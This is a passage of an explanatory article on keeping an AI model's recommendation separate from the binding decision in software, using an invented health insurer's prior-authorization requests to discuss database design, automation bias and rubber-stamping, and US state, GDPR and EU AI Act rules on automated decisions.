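# Separating an AI system's recommendation from the binding decision in software

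## What a recommendation, a decision and a status are

Organisations that handle many cases, such as insurers, employers, immigration offices and software teams, often let an AI system suggest what to do with each one. Many say that the system only advises, and that a person or a fixed rule decides. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the software around the AI system: where it stores the suggestion, which other programs act on it, and what happens to a case that nobody opens. Separating recommendation from decision means building that software so that the AI system's output affects no one until a person or rule with authority has decided.

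A hypothetical health insurer requires prior authorization for certain treatments, meaning it must approve them before it agrees to pay. Doctors send it 1,000 requests a day. A model reads each request and the accompanying medical documents, then recommends approving 600 and denying 400. The insurer approves the 600 under a rule it wrote in advance, and its policy requires a clinician to decide the other 400.

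The insurer is invented, but the arrangement is common enough. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a 2024 survey of large American health insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, began a similar pilot in six states in January 2026. Technology companies review requests for a short list of services, including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and earn a share of the savings. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the pilot aims for "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but a human clinician must review every refusal.

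### The terms, on one request

For example, a doctor's office submits request 417 at 9:02 on a Tuesday, asking an insurer to cover an MRI scan of a patient's lower back. The insurer's coverage rules require physiotherapy first. The model finds no sign of physiotherapy in the documents and outputs "deny".

That output is a **recommendation**, meaning an AI system's output about what the outcome of a case should be, with no effect of its own. A **decision** is the act, by a person or rule with authority, that fixes the outcome. Request 417 has no decision until a clinician makes one, however confident the model's output looks. Health software already has terms for this difference. HL7 is the body behind FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records. HL7's *CodeSystem request-intent* defines a "proposal" as a suggestion "without providing an authorization to act", whereas an "order"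 carries that authorization.

A rule can settle a case because people with authority wrote it. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM is automated decision-making), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a shop that decides in advance which payment cards it takes. The till accepts or rejects each card, but the guidance attributes the decision to the human who set the rule. It treats a lettings platform differently. The platform's software weighs a person's letting history, ratings and behaviour and then allows or blocks the lease, so the system itself makes a judgement about the person. The insurer's 600 approvals are more like the lettings example than the till. Someone wrote the rule "approve whatever the model recommends approving", but the model's evaluation settles each case.

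The **status** is the field that records where a case stands and, once the case is decided, its outcome. As soon as the model finishes, the status of request 417 should be "pending review", which means that the case is waiting for a person to decide it. The **reviewer** is the person who examines the case and has authority to decide it either way. In this example, the reviewer is a clinician. Someone who can only confirm a denial, or who needs a manager's signature to reverse one, is not a reviewer in this sense.

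A **downstream system** is any program, organisation or person that receives the record and acts on it. Request 417's downstream systems are the program that mails letters to patients, the program that pays claims, and the doctor's office, where a receptionist will book or cancel the scan depending on the record.

Small differences in how an organisation words its policy can lead to different software. In one answer, CMS has a clinician "review every non-affirmation" (a refusal at this stage). In another, a licensed clinician, "not a machine", makes any recommendation against coverage. A developer working from the first answer could give the clinician a finished denial to check, while one working from the second would have to give the clinician a case with no recommendation against coverage yet.

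FHIR also has a standard form for an insurer's answer to a request like this one. In the draft of its next version, HL7's *Resource ClaimResponse*, the "outcome" field shows how far the processing has got (queued, complete, partial or error) and the "decision" field holds the result. HL7 uses "status" more narrowly than the definition above, for the state of the document itself (active, cancelled, draft or entered in error). The status and outcome fields are required but the decision field is optional, so an insurer can send a valid response that contains no decision. The codes in HL7's *CodeSystem claim-decision* include "approved", "denied", "partial" and "pending", and the definition of "pending" mentions manual review as a possible reason. The form has a place for the insurer's name but none for the person or program that reached the decision.

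### One column for everything

The simplest way to build the insurer's system is a table with one row per request and a single column, `result`, for the answer. The model fills in the column, and a clinician who disagrees may change it later. This looks fine on a diagram because the clinician comes after the model and can overrule it. An insurer could end up with this design without choosing it, because the column already existed when clinicians filled it in themselves, and all the other programs already read it.

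For example, at 9:03 the model writes "denied" in `result` for request 417. At noon the daily letter program mails a refusal to every patient whose row contains "denied". At 3:40 p.m. a clinician opens the request, finds the physiotherapy notes in a scanned attachment that the model had missed, and changes the entry to "approved".

The patient gets a letter refusing the scan even though the clinician did the job properly and the letter program has no bug. The program's developer reasonably assumed that `result` holds the insurer's answer, but from 9:03 to 3:40 it held the model's. The ICO's draft guidance states that human involvement has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change the recommendation. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) includes a similar requirement among its conditions for human authority over military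 systems. It calls this requirement "non-self-execution", which means that a model's output must not directly trigger a consequential action. The model's output did trigger the refusal letter, which is the same fault with lower stakes.

Suppose instead that two clinicians are off sick and nobody reaches request 417. The column already contains "denied", so the denial takes effect without review. If the clinicians get through 250 of the day's 400 cases, the other 150 patients have a denial that no person has considered. Their rows look the same as those of patients whose denial a clinician examined and confirmed, so the backlog is invisible. Worse, the insurer benefits from the backlog, because it does not pay for requests that nobody opens. Checking a sample of the denials would not fix this. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot-checking as meaningful human involvement because some cases never get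 checked.

The clinician's correction at 3:40 also erases the model's recommendation, because "approved" replaces "denied". Microsoft's *Event Sourcing pattern*, a guide for software architects, explains that systems that update data in place store only the latest state, and that without a separate log of each operation "history is lost". A manager at the insurer therefore can't count how often clinicians overrule the model. If the model regularly misses scanned attachments, each clinician who notices and corrects a row also erases the evidence of the error.

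Then, some months later, a different patient complains about request 418. The `result` column contains "denied", and the insurer has to explain who denied the treatment. Any of these could have happened:

- The model recommended denial, and a clinician read the file and agreed.
- The model recommended denial, and a clinician glanced at the screen and moved on.
- The model recommended denial, and nobody opened the case.
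- The model recommended approval, and an employee changed it to a denial.

Nobody can tell from the column which history occurred. The insurer may sincerely say that a clinician decided, because its policy requires one to, but the policy is its only evidence. The ICO asks organisations to record how the human took part in the decision, and a single column has no room for that record. Storing the recommendation and the decision separately, each with its author and time, would identify the third and fourth histories but would not distinguish the first from the second.

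### A reviewer who agrees without judging

Two habits can make a person's agreement less meaningful than it looks. **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it partly to people's preference for mental shortcuts and partly to their belief that the automated system's judgement is better than their own. A clinician with automation bias may well open the file on request 417, see the physiotherapy notes, and still conclude that the model must be right. **Rubber-stamping** is approving recommendations without examining the cases. It can come from laziness, but workload is usually enough to explain it. At five minutes each, the insurer's 400 cases take about 33 hours of clinicians' time a day, which would occupy about four people full-time. At thirty seconds each, one person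 finishes in under three and a half hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that putting a person into every decision is the strongest and slowest form of control, and that it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds missing context and missing skills to the causes, and says that people may also follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

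Both habits produce the same database record as careful agreement. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, worries in Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* that a lack of meaningful human review of AI recommendations may lead to wrongful denials.

Organisations can also be wrong about whether their software recommends or decides. For *Recruitment rewired*, the regulator ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most employers had thought their tools only supported decisions. The employers volunteered their evidence and ICO did not audit them, so the finding is a strong hint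 rather than a measurement, although employers who volunteer are probably not the most careless ones.

Courts may also treat a recommendation as a decision. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. SCHUFA did not grant or refuse loans. The court held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Calling a field `recommendation` therefore does not settle whether it is legally a decision if the people who receive it nearly always do what it suggests.

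In July 2026 the chief financial officer of the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have taken similar positions. Stacie Sutter, whose company handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so has a stake in the dispute, grants in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* that this is technically true, but she objects that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". At the invented insurer, clinicians could decide all 400 cases with great care, in a database with every field in the right place, and the model would still have selected which 400 patients faced a possible denial. The clinicians would also see only requests that the model had marked for refusal, which may well affect their sense of what a normal request looks like.

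Separate fields are therefore necessary, because without them a letter program can override even a conscientious clinician's decision. But they do not make the clinician's judgement independent, which depends on what the clinician sees, how much time there is for each case, and whether anybody checks. Building such a system roughly follows the path of a request, from storing the recommendation to the reviewer's screen, the messages to other systems and the log, with tests of the whole system at the end. Before any of that, the insurer has to decide which outcomes, if any, the model's output may make final without a person, a question it has so far taken for granted.

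## Choosing which outcomes a machine may make final

Before anyone writes code, the insurer needs a list of every possible outcome of a request and the person or rule that may issue each one. Someone with authority over coverage should write it, probably the medical director with a lawyer's help. Otherwise the developers will set the policy by guessing what the insurer wants, because their program has to do something with every output.

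The list of possible outcomes is usually longer than "approve" and "deny". The insurer can approve ten physiotherapy sessions when the doctor asked for twenty. It can close a request because the doctor's office never sent the missing notes, or withdraw an approval it gave last month. Closing a request over missing notes leaves the patient without the scan, even though staff may think of outcomes like this as paperwork.

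The insurer then asks whether each outcome is adverse, reversible and legally significant. An **adverse outcome** is a decision that denies, ends or reduces something for the person concerned. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027, defines the term similarly but also includes worse prices or terms that are likely to limit someone's access to a service. A partial approval is adverse under both definitions.

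Reversibility depends on how much harm remains after the insurer corrects its mistake. The insurer can overturn a wrongful denial on appeal, but the patient has still spent six weeks in pain. It cannot undo a wrongful approval once the scan has taken place, but the loss is mostly its own money. An outcome is legally significant if it changes someone's entitlements or triggers a legal duty, such as a duty to explain a refusal or to have a physician make that decision.

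For the invented insurer, the answers might look like this:

| Outcome | Adverse? | Reversible? | Legally significant? | Who or what may issue it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve as requested | No | Not after treatment, but the insurer bears the cost | Yes, the insurer has to pay | Automatic lane or clinician |
| Approve in part, or approve a cheaper alternative | Yes | Partly, since the delay remains | Yes | Clinician |
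| Deny as not medically necessary | Yes | Partly, since the delay remains | Yes | Clinician |
| Deny because the patient is not insured or the plan excludes the treatment | Yes | Partly, since the delay remains | Yes | Trained claims employee |
| Close because documents never arrived | Yes, in effect | Mostly, since the doctor can resubmit | Yes | Trained claims employee, after contacting the doctor's office |
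| End an approval already given | Yes | Often not, if treatment stops midway | Yes | Clinician |
| Withdraw the request | No, if the doctor wants it | Yes | Hardly | Doctor's office only |
| Ask for missing documents (the case stays open) | No, but it causes delay | Yes | Hardly | Fixed rule, once per request; after that, an employee |

In the **automatic lane**, a case becomes final without a person, under a rule set in advance. The authority for an automatic approval comes from the rule, so the model does not appear in the last column, and the insurer should record who signed the rule and when. The rule could also contain conditions that don't depend on the model. For example, it might approve a request only if the model recommends approval, the patient is insured on the treatment date, the treatment is on a list that the medical director maintains, and the cost is below $5,000. Suppose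 all 600 of the day's recommended approvals meet these conditions.

Some rows are debatable, such as the one for refusing a patient whose insurance has lapsed. Membership records lag, so a fixed rule that only compares two dates could wrongly refuse a patient who changed jobs on Monday but doesn't appear in the records until Friday. An insurer with very reliable records could reasonably let the rule decide. An outcome missing from the table should have no issuer, so that a new code in a vendor's update can't become final before anyone has thought about it.

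### Automatic approvals and human denials

In the table, favourable outcomes may be automatic, but adverse ones need a person. Medicare's pilot works the same way, with automatic approvals and human refusals.

The main argument for this rule is that wrong approvals and wrong denials harm different parties. If the model wrongly approves an MRI scan, the insurer loses perhaps $1,000, and the insurer chose the model and can change it. If the model wrongly denies one, the harm falls on a patient who had no say in choosing the model and may not know how to appeal. The rule also saves clinicians' time for the cases where a mistake hurts someone. Reviewing all 1,000 daily requests at five minutes each would take about 83 hours instead of 33. The rule also slightly improves the insurer's incentives, because a denial now takes five minutes of a clinician's time while an approval takes almost no effort.

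In exchange, the insurer pays for whatever the model wrongly approves. Having clinicians review the 600 daily approvals would take 50 hours a day and cost $7,500 at $150 an hour. If a wrongly approved request costs $1,000 on average, the reviews save money only if clinicians catch at least eight a day, or about 1.3% of the approvals. Wrong approvals could become more common over time, because doctors' offices will learn which phrases lead to approval and some will use them whether or not they fit the patient. A clinician who checks a random sample of automatic approvals afterwards would notice this. Sampling suits approvals because finding a mistake late usually costs only money, but it is a poor safeguard for denials.

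A wrongful approval usually does less harm than a wrongful refusal, but not always, since unnecessary spinal surgery can leave a patient worse off. The medical director can keep such treatments off the automatic approval list. Making only approvals automatic also gives 600 patients an answer within a minute, while 400 wait for a clinician. If the model recommends approval less often for patients of small clinics that send blurry scans, those patients wait longer even if a clinician eventually approves all their requests.

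The asymmetric rule doesn't work when people compete for something scarce. An employer with 300 applicants and ten interview slots can't automate the invitations and leave the rejections to a person, because inviting ten applicants rejects the other 290. The same is true of school places and grants from a fixed budget. In these cases a person has to make the favourable decisions as well as the unfavourable ones.

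### State laws on health insurance denials

Several American states have written the part of this rule that covers adverse outcomes into their health insurance law. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids an AI tool to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that determination after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The ban on modifying care is a good reason to send partial approvals to a clinician. The ban on delaying care is harder to apply to software, because an automatic request for documents is itself a delay. An insurer whose program sends three requests in a row is arguably letting the program do what the law forbids, so the table allows only one.

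Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include a model. Arizona's law therefore regulates how the decision is made as well as who makes it, which is the main concern of California's law. In Arizona, the insurer's table would have to name the medical director specifically, rather than allow any clinician.

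Texas chose stricter wording in SB 815 (2025), which forbids using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination, wholly or partly. Read strictly, "partly" might even rule out showing the clinician a recommendation to deny. A cautious insurer could have the model send the cases it would recommend denying to review without a suggested outcome. Colorado's law on AI in health coverage decisions, HB 26-1139, takes effect in January 2027, according to the legal news site National Law Review.

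Federal law mostly shields health plans that employers fund themselves from these state insurance laws, and those plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work. An insurer that administers both kinds of plan could legally run two authority tables, but applying the stricter one to everyone would be simpler and safer.

### SCHUFA and the score that was a decision

A court could treat a model's output as the decision even if an insurer sends every denial to a clinician. The CJEU's judgment on SCHUFA, the German credit agency, shows how this can happen under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's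 explicit consent, but these exceptions carry additional duties.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) recounts a case in which a lender refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase any that was wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a business secret. She sought help from the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse without success. The dispute then reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a decision.

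SCHUFA's natural defence was that it has no contract with the borrower and only informs the lenders, who decide. The CJEU rejected this largely because of how the lenders used its scores. According to the Wiesbaden court, they drew "strongly" on the scores and almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient.

The CJEU also considered what would happen to the borrower if the score did not count as a decision. Under the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. The woman could not have demanded this from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have provided it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court wanted to close this "lacuna in legal protection".

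Verfassungsblog points out that under the "draws strongly" test, the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it as a cut-off and mere information when another bank weighs it among other things. SCHUFA has to inform people before it processes their data, when it can't yet know how a bank will use the score. The court also set no numerical threshold for "strongly".

A European version of the invented insurer would therefore want to know its **agreement rate**, the share of reviewed cases in which the decision matches the recommendation. If clinicians confirm 398 of 400 recommended denials, their review starts to resemble the lenders' use of SCHUFA's scores. But the model may be right that often, so the insurer would also need evidence of what its clinicians did with the files.

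The wording of Article 22 also covers automatic approvals, because it applies to decisions with legal effects whether they are good or bad for the person, and a promise to pay for a scan has a legal effect. If an automated decision uses health data, the article generally also requires the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. So a European insurer can't assume that its 600 automatic approvals are lawful just because no patient would object to them.

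### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado regulates AI outputs that influence a decision as well as those that make one. Senate Bill 26-189 applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. An output does this if it is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Trivial and clerical uses do not count. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that the law has no general exception for outputs that a human reviews.

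On 19 November 2026 the state's Department of Law adopted rules that make material influence much easier to establish. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), written for recruiters, quotes the adopted Rule 6.2, which presumes material influence if the system produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer (the organisation using the system) reviews it before or during the decision. For the presumption to apply under the October draft, the decision-maker had to see the output and the decision also had to match it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

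Rule 6.3 illustrates this with a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

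Staney also lists the evidence that helps an employer rebut the presumption:

- The person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the output.
- That person had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- That person had the authority to conduct their own review, and the expertise.
- The employer has made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

A clinician who spends thirty seconds on each denial could meet the authority and expertise requirement but would struggle to meet the time requirement. The invented insurer's treatment decisions would largely escape this law. The act deems insurers compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an existing Colorado statute on insurers' algorithms, and it exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from most of its duties. HIPAA generally covers health insurers. The act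 would still apply when the insurer uses AI to hire its clinicians.

The presumption determines only whether the law covers a system, not whether anyone did something wrong. An employer with a covered system must tell candidates that it uses one and explain the system's role within 30 days of a rejection. A rejected candidate can then ask for a human review, which the employer must provide if that is commercially reasonable. Under the statute, the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must "not default to the system output". The adopted rules bar AI from assisting in this review. An employer that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable needs specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

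The rules were still not final on 3 December 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the attorney general must first issue a formal opinion, and the department must then file the rules with the Secretary of State. They become final twenty days after publication. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order keeps the attorney general from enforcing it for now. The order comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's earlier AI law of 2024. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) reported that the order also covers any replacement law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the new act. Enforcement can't begin until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

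### California's narrower test and the case against Colorado's

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but cover far fewer systems. They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains this as using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover healthcare services but not insurance.

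Colorado's careful hiring manager passes all three parts of California's test, so California's rules do not cover that employer's system. Colorado's law does cover it unless the employer rebuts the presumption that the output mattered. The manager who picks the top name on the list brings the system under both states' rules. The two tests depend on rather similar facts about what the human did, and much of the practical difference comes from Colorado's presumption.

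Business groups say that Colorado's test is too broad. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued during the rulemaking that any "non-de minimis factor" is a significantly lower threshold than California's and that the law's vagueness could disrupt routine business. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to narrow the presumption to what the statute requires. The groups' best example is probably a case where the human and the machine agree independently, which speakers raised at the October hearing (Legal 500, *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate Ahead Of January*, 2026). A manager may interview everyone, ignore the scores and happen to choose the highest-scoring candidate. Unless the employer kept good notes,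 it then has to explain the score's role to the rejected candidates, even though the score didn't affect the decision.

That is a real drawback, but the objection is weaker than it seems. The legislature chose the low threshold, and the statute expressly lets the attorney general set presumptions. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner also point out that an organisation would have little reason to use a tool whose output made no difference. More importantly, the employer can ask the manager how they used the score, while a rejected candidate has no way of finding out, so it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the employer. An employer that can't meet it can still use the tool, but must give notices, explanations and in some cases a second review.

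The reply is weaker for small employers. Colorado's law has no size threshold, so a firm of ten people needs the same sort of evidence as a bank. One easy solution might be for the manager to record a choice before seeing any score, because then nobody would have reviewed the output before or during the decision. This doesn't help if the tool has already chosen which candidates the manager interviews. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), another law firm's summary of the adopted rules, lists filtering and narrowing the information as a separate way for a tool to influence the decision.

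### Preparatory tasks and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on the idea of material influence, but uses it to decide which systems have to meet its stricter requirements. The act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system intended for one of these uses if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system has to do one of four things:

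- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

Putting a patient's scanned notes in date order for a clinician would be preparatory, but recommending "deny" is much harder to describe that way. The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health or performance at work. This excludes most tools that score or rank individuals, whatever their makers call the output.

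Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. But they can oversee a system without deciding each case. The article requires people to verify a result before anyone acts on it only for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two people must generally do so. A system could therefore comply with Article 14 and still issue final denials, unless Article 22 of the GDPR or another law prevents it.

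Both articles were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Even then, a private insurer's treatment approvals may fall outside the high-risk list. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare, but it doesn't mention a private insurer's decision whether to pay for a particular scan. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies and isn't limited to a list of uses.

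## Storing the recommendation and the decision as separate records

Once the insurer has settled who may issue each outcome, its developers need to store the model's recommendation and the insurer's decision. The original `result` column fails because it holds both. Four common replacements are a "reviewed" flag beside the old column, two columns in one row, two linked tables, and an event log from which a program works out the status. They differ in how easily someone can mistake the model's recommendation for the insurer's decision, and in how much work they take to build.

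### A flag or a second column

The easiest repair, which a developer could make in an afternoon, is to keep `result` and add a yes/no column called `reviewed`. At 9:03 the model writes "denied" in `result` for request 417, the MRI scan, and `reviewed` stays at "no" until a clinician has examined the case. If the letter program mails refusals only where `reviewed` is "yes", the patient gets no letter at noon. A manager can also count the rows still waiting for review.

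But `result` still contains "denied", and a program that reads it is safe only if its developer remembered to check the flag. If six programs read the column and someone updates only five, the sixth still treats the model's output as final. That program might be the one that tells the doctor's receptionist whether to book the scan. The flag can also stay set after the result changes. Suppose a clinician approves request 417 and sets `reviewed` to "yes". A week later the doctor's office adds a document, and the model runs again and replaces the clinician's "approved" with "denied". The row now contains a denial marked as reviewed, although no clinician denied the request.

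Two columns in the same row, `recommendation` and `decision`, are much better than a single `result` column. The model writes only to `recommendation`, and `decision` stays empty until a clinician fills it in. A letter program that reads `decision` before then gets an empty value, even if its developer knew nothing about the review process. The insurer can also count each **override**, a decision that differs from the recommendation, because the clinician's answer no longer overwrites the model's. The main drawback is that developers have to change every program that used to read `result`, which could take weeks at an insurer with old software.

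One row still has room for only one recommendation and one decision. Suppose a clinician overrides the model's "deny" and approves request 417 on Tuesday. On Friday, the insurer installs a better model and reruns the week's requests. The new model reads the scanned attachment and outputs "approve", which replaces "deny" in the row. The row now looks as if the clinician and the model agreed from the start. Appeals cause a similar problem, because the new decision replaces the one the patient appealed against. Two columns are probably enough for an organisation that runs its model once per case and never reopens a decision, but few health insurers work that way.

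### Two linked tables

With separate tables, a request can accumulate as many recommendations and decisions as it needs. In SQL, the usual language for databases, a short definition could look like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE recommendation (
  request_id         integer   NOT NULL,
  recommendation_no  integer   NOT NULL,
  request_version    integer   NOT NULL,
  suggestion         text      NOT NULL CHECK (suggestion IN
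    ('suggests approval', 'suggests denial',
     'inconclusive', 'not evaluated')),
  model_version      text      NOT NULL,
  issued_at          timestamp NOT NULL,
  PRIMARY KEY (request_id, recommendation_no)
);

CREATE TABLE decision (
  request_id         integer   NOT NULL,
  decision_no        integer   NOT NULL,
  request_version    integer   NOT NULL,
  recommendation_no  integer   NOT NULL,
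  outcome            text      NOT NULL CHECK (outcome IN
    ('approved', 'approved in part', 'denied',
     'closed', 'ended', 'withdrawn')),
  decided_by         text      NOT NULL,
  reason             text      NOT NULL,
  decided_at         timestamp NOT NULL,
  PRIMARY KEY (request_id, decision_no),
  FOREIGN KEY (request_id, recommendation_no)
    REFERENCES recommendation
);
```

`NOT NULL` requires a value in a field, and `CHECK` limits a field to the listed words. The `FOREIGN KEY` lines link the tables, so the database rejects a decision that cites a recommendation that doesn't exist or that belongs to another patient's request. `decided_by` holds a person's name or, for automatic approvals, the rule's name.

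On request 417, the overridden denial now goes like this:

| Time | What happens | In `recommendation` | In `decision` | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9:02 | The doctor's office submits the request (version 1) | Nothing | Nothing | Received |
| 9:03 | The model finishes | No. 1: suggests denial | Nothing | Pending review |
| 12:00 | The letter program searches `decision` for denials and finds none for this patient | No. 1: suggests denial | Nothing | Pending review |
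| 3:40 p.m. | A clinician finds the physiotherapy notes and approves the scan | No. 1: suggests denial | No. 1: approved, citing version 1 and recommendation no. 1 | Approved |
| Friday | The insurer runs its new model | No. 1: suggests denial; no. 2: suggests approval | No. 1: approved, citing version 1 and recommendation no. 1 | Approved |

After Friday's run, the insurer can still see that the clinician overrode the model, because the decision cites recommendation no. 1.

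Designs for other kinds of work use the same structure. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software projects. Each coding agent's proposal records the version of the project it is based on, and a separate decision record includes the person who decided, the policy and the reason. A rejected proposal stays on file but does not change the project. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) puts the evidence, the AI agents' arguments and the decision in separate documents with a shared identifier.

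The two tables make everyday programming somewhat harder. To get the current answer, a program has to find the latest row in `decision`, and a report on overrides has to join both tables. Separate tables also don't prevent the model's own program from inserting a row in `decision`. Whether it can do so depends on who has permission to write to that table.

### Rules for filling in the tables

Until someone decides request 417, the `decision` table has no row for it. This is safer than a column with a default value, which another program could misread as a decision.

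When a clinician does decide, the software should store the outcome the clinician chose and never copy it from the recommendation. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for learning from clinicians' overrides, does copy it when the clinician chooses "accept" rather than "modify" or "reject". The paper has a good reason to keep the response to a click or two, since it describes even ten seconds of extra input as intolerable on a platform that handles dozens of recommendations an hour. At the insurer, ten seconds on each of 400 cases would add about 67 minutes a day. But a button labelled "Deny" takes no longer to press than one labelled "Accept", and its meaning doesn't depend on what the model last wrote. If the model runs again while the clinician is reading, "Accept" could approve a suggestion the clinician never saw.

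Nobody should edit a recommendation after the model has issued it, even to correct an obvious mistake. If an employee changes "suggests denial" to "suggests approval" after the clinician has found the notes, the model appears to have been right. If the model runs again, its new recommendation should go in a new row. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work that people and AI agents share, also includes a fingerprint of the draft that the person changed in its override record. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, so it no longer matches if anyone later alters the draft.

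Each decision also records the version of the request it was based on. For example, a clinician opens request 417 at 3:30 to consider a scan of the lower back. At 3:35 the doctor's office changes the request to a scan of the whole spine, and at 3:40 the clinician presses "Approve". Without version numbers, the insurer would approve a scan that the clinician never considered. This is a **stale approval**, an approval based on an outdated version of the request. If the clinician's screen sends "version 1" with the approval, the program can detect that the request is now at version 2, refuse to save the decision and show the clinician what changed.

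Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, tested a similar check on software that lets AI agents shop. Each decision carried fingerprints of the facts behind it, such as the price, the stock and the returns policy. In each of seven invented scenarios, the software permitted an action, one of these facts changed, and the software then blocked the old decision. When Sfiris switched off the check, an outdated decision went through. These tests can show that the mechanism works, but not how often a real business would need it. The insurer would also have to choose which facts count, so that a clinician has to start again if the body part changes but not if a phone number is corrected.

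### A log of events

In the most thorough design, programs only add events to the end of a log, and the software works out a request's status by reading its events in order. The log for request 417 might contain "request received", "recommendation issued: suggests denial", "opened by clinician" and "decision: approved". The software could treat a request with a recommendation but no decision as pending review. Because the status isn't stored in an editable field, nobody can turn a request into a denial without adding a decision event.

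In *ESAA*, dos Santos Filho (2026) builds this kind of system for AI agents that write software. The agents may only submit proposals in a fixed format. An ordinary program checks each proposal, adds it to the log and computes the state of the project. It can later replay the whole log to check that the stored state still matches. The two tests used small projects, one with 9 tasks and one with 50. The program never had to reject an agent's output in either, so they provide little evidence of what happens when an agent breaks the rules.

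The log takes little storage or processing time. In the larger project, 86 events took up about 15 kilobytes. At that rate, an insurer with 1,000 requests a day and six events per request would add about one megabyte a day. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for coding agents, reports that saving an event takes less than a millisecond. The main burden is on developers, who have to keep ten-year-old events readable as the format changes. Most other programs are still built to read an ordinary table, so the developers usually also keep a computed copy of the status, which can lag behind the log. A mistake in the rule that computes the status could also affect every request at once.

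For the invented insurer, two linked tables are probably the best choice. They fix the failures of the single column, and most database developers could build them without learning a new technique. A full event log makes more sense where many people and programs work on the same case at once, or where disputes often depend on who did what first.

### Different words for suggestions and decisions

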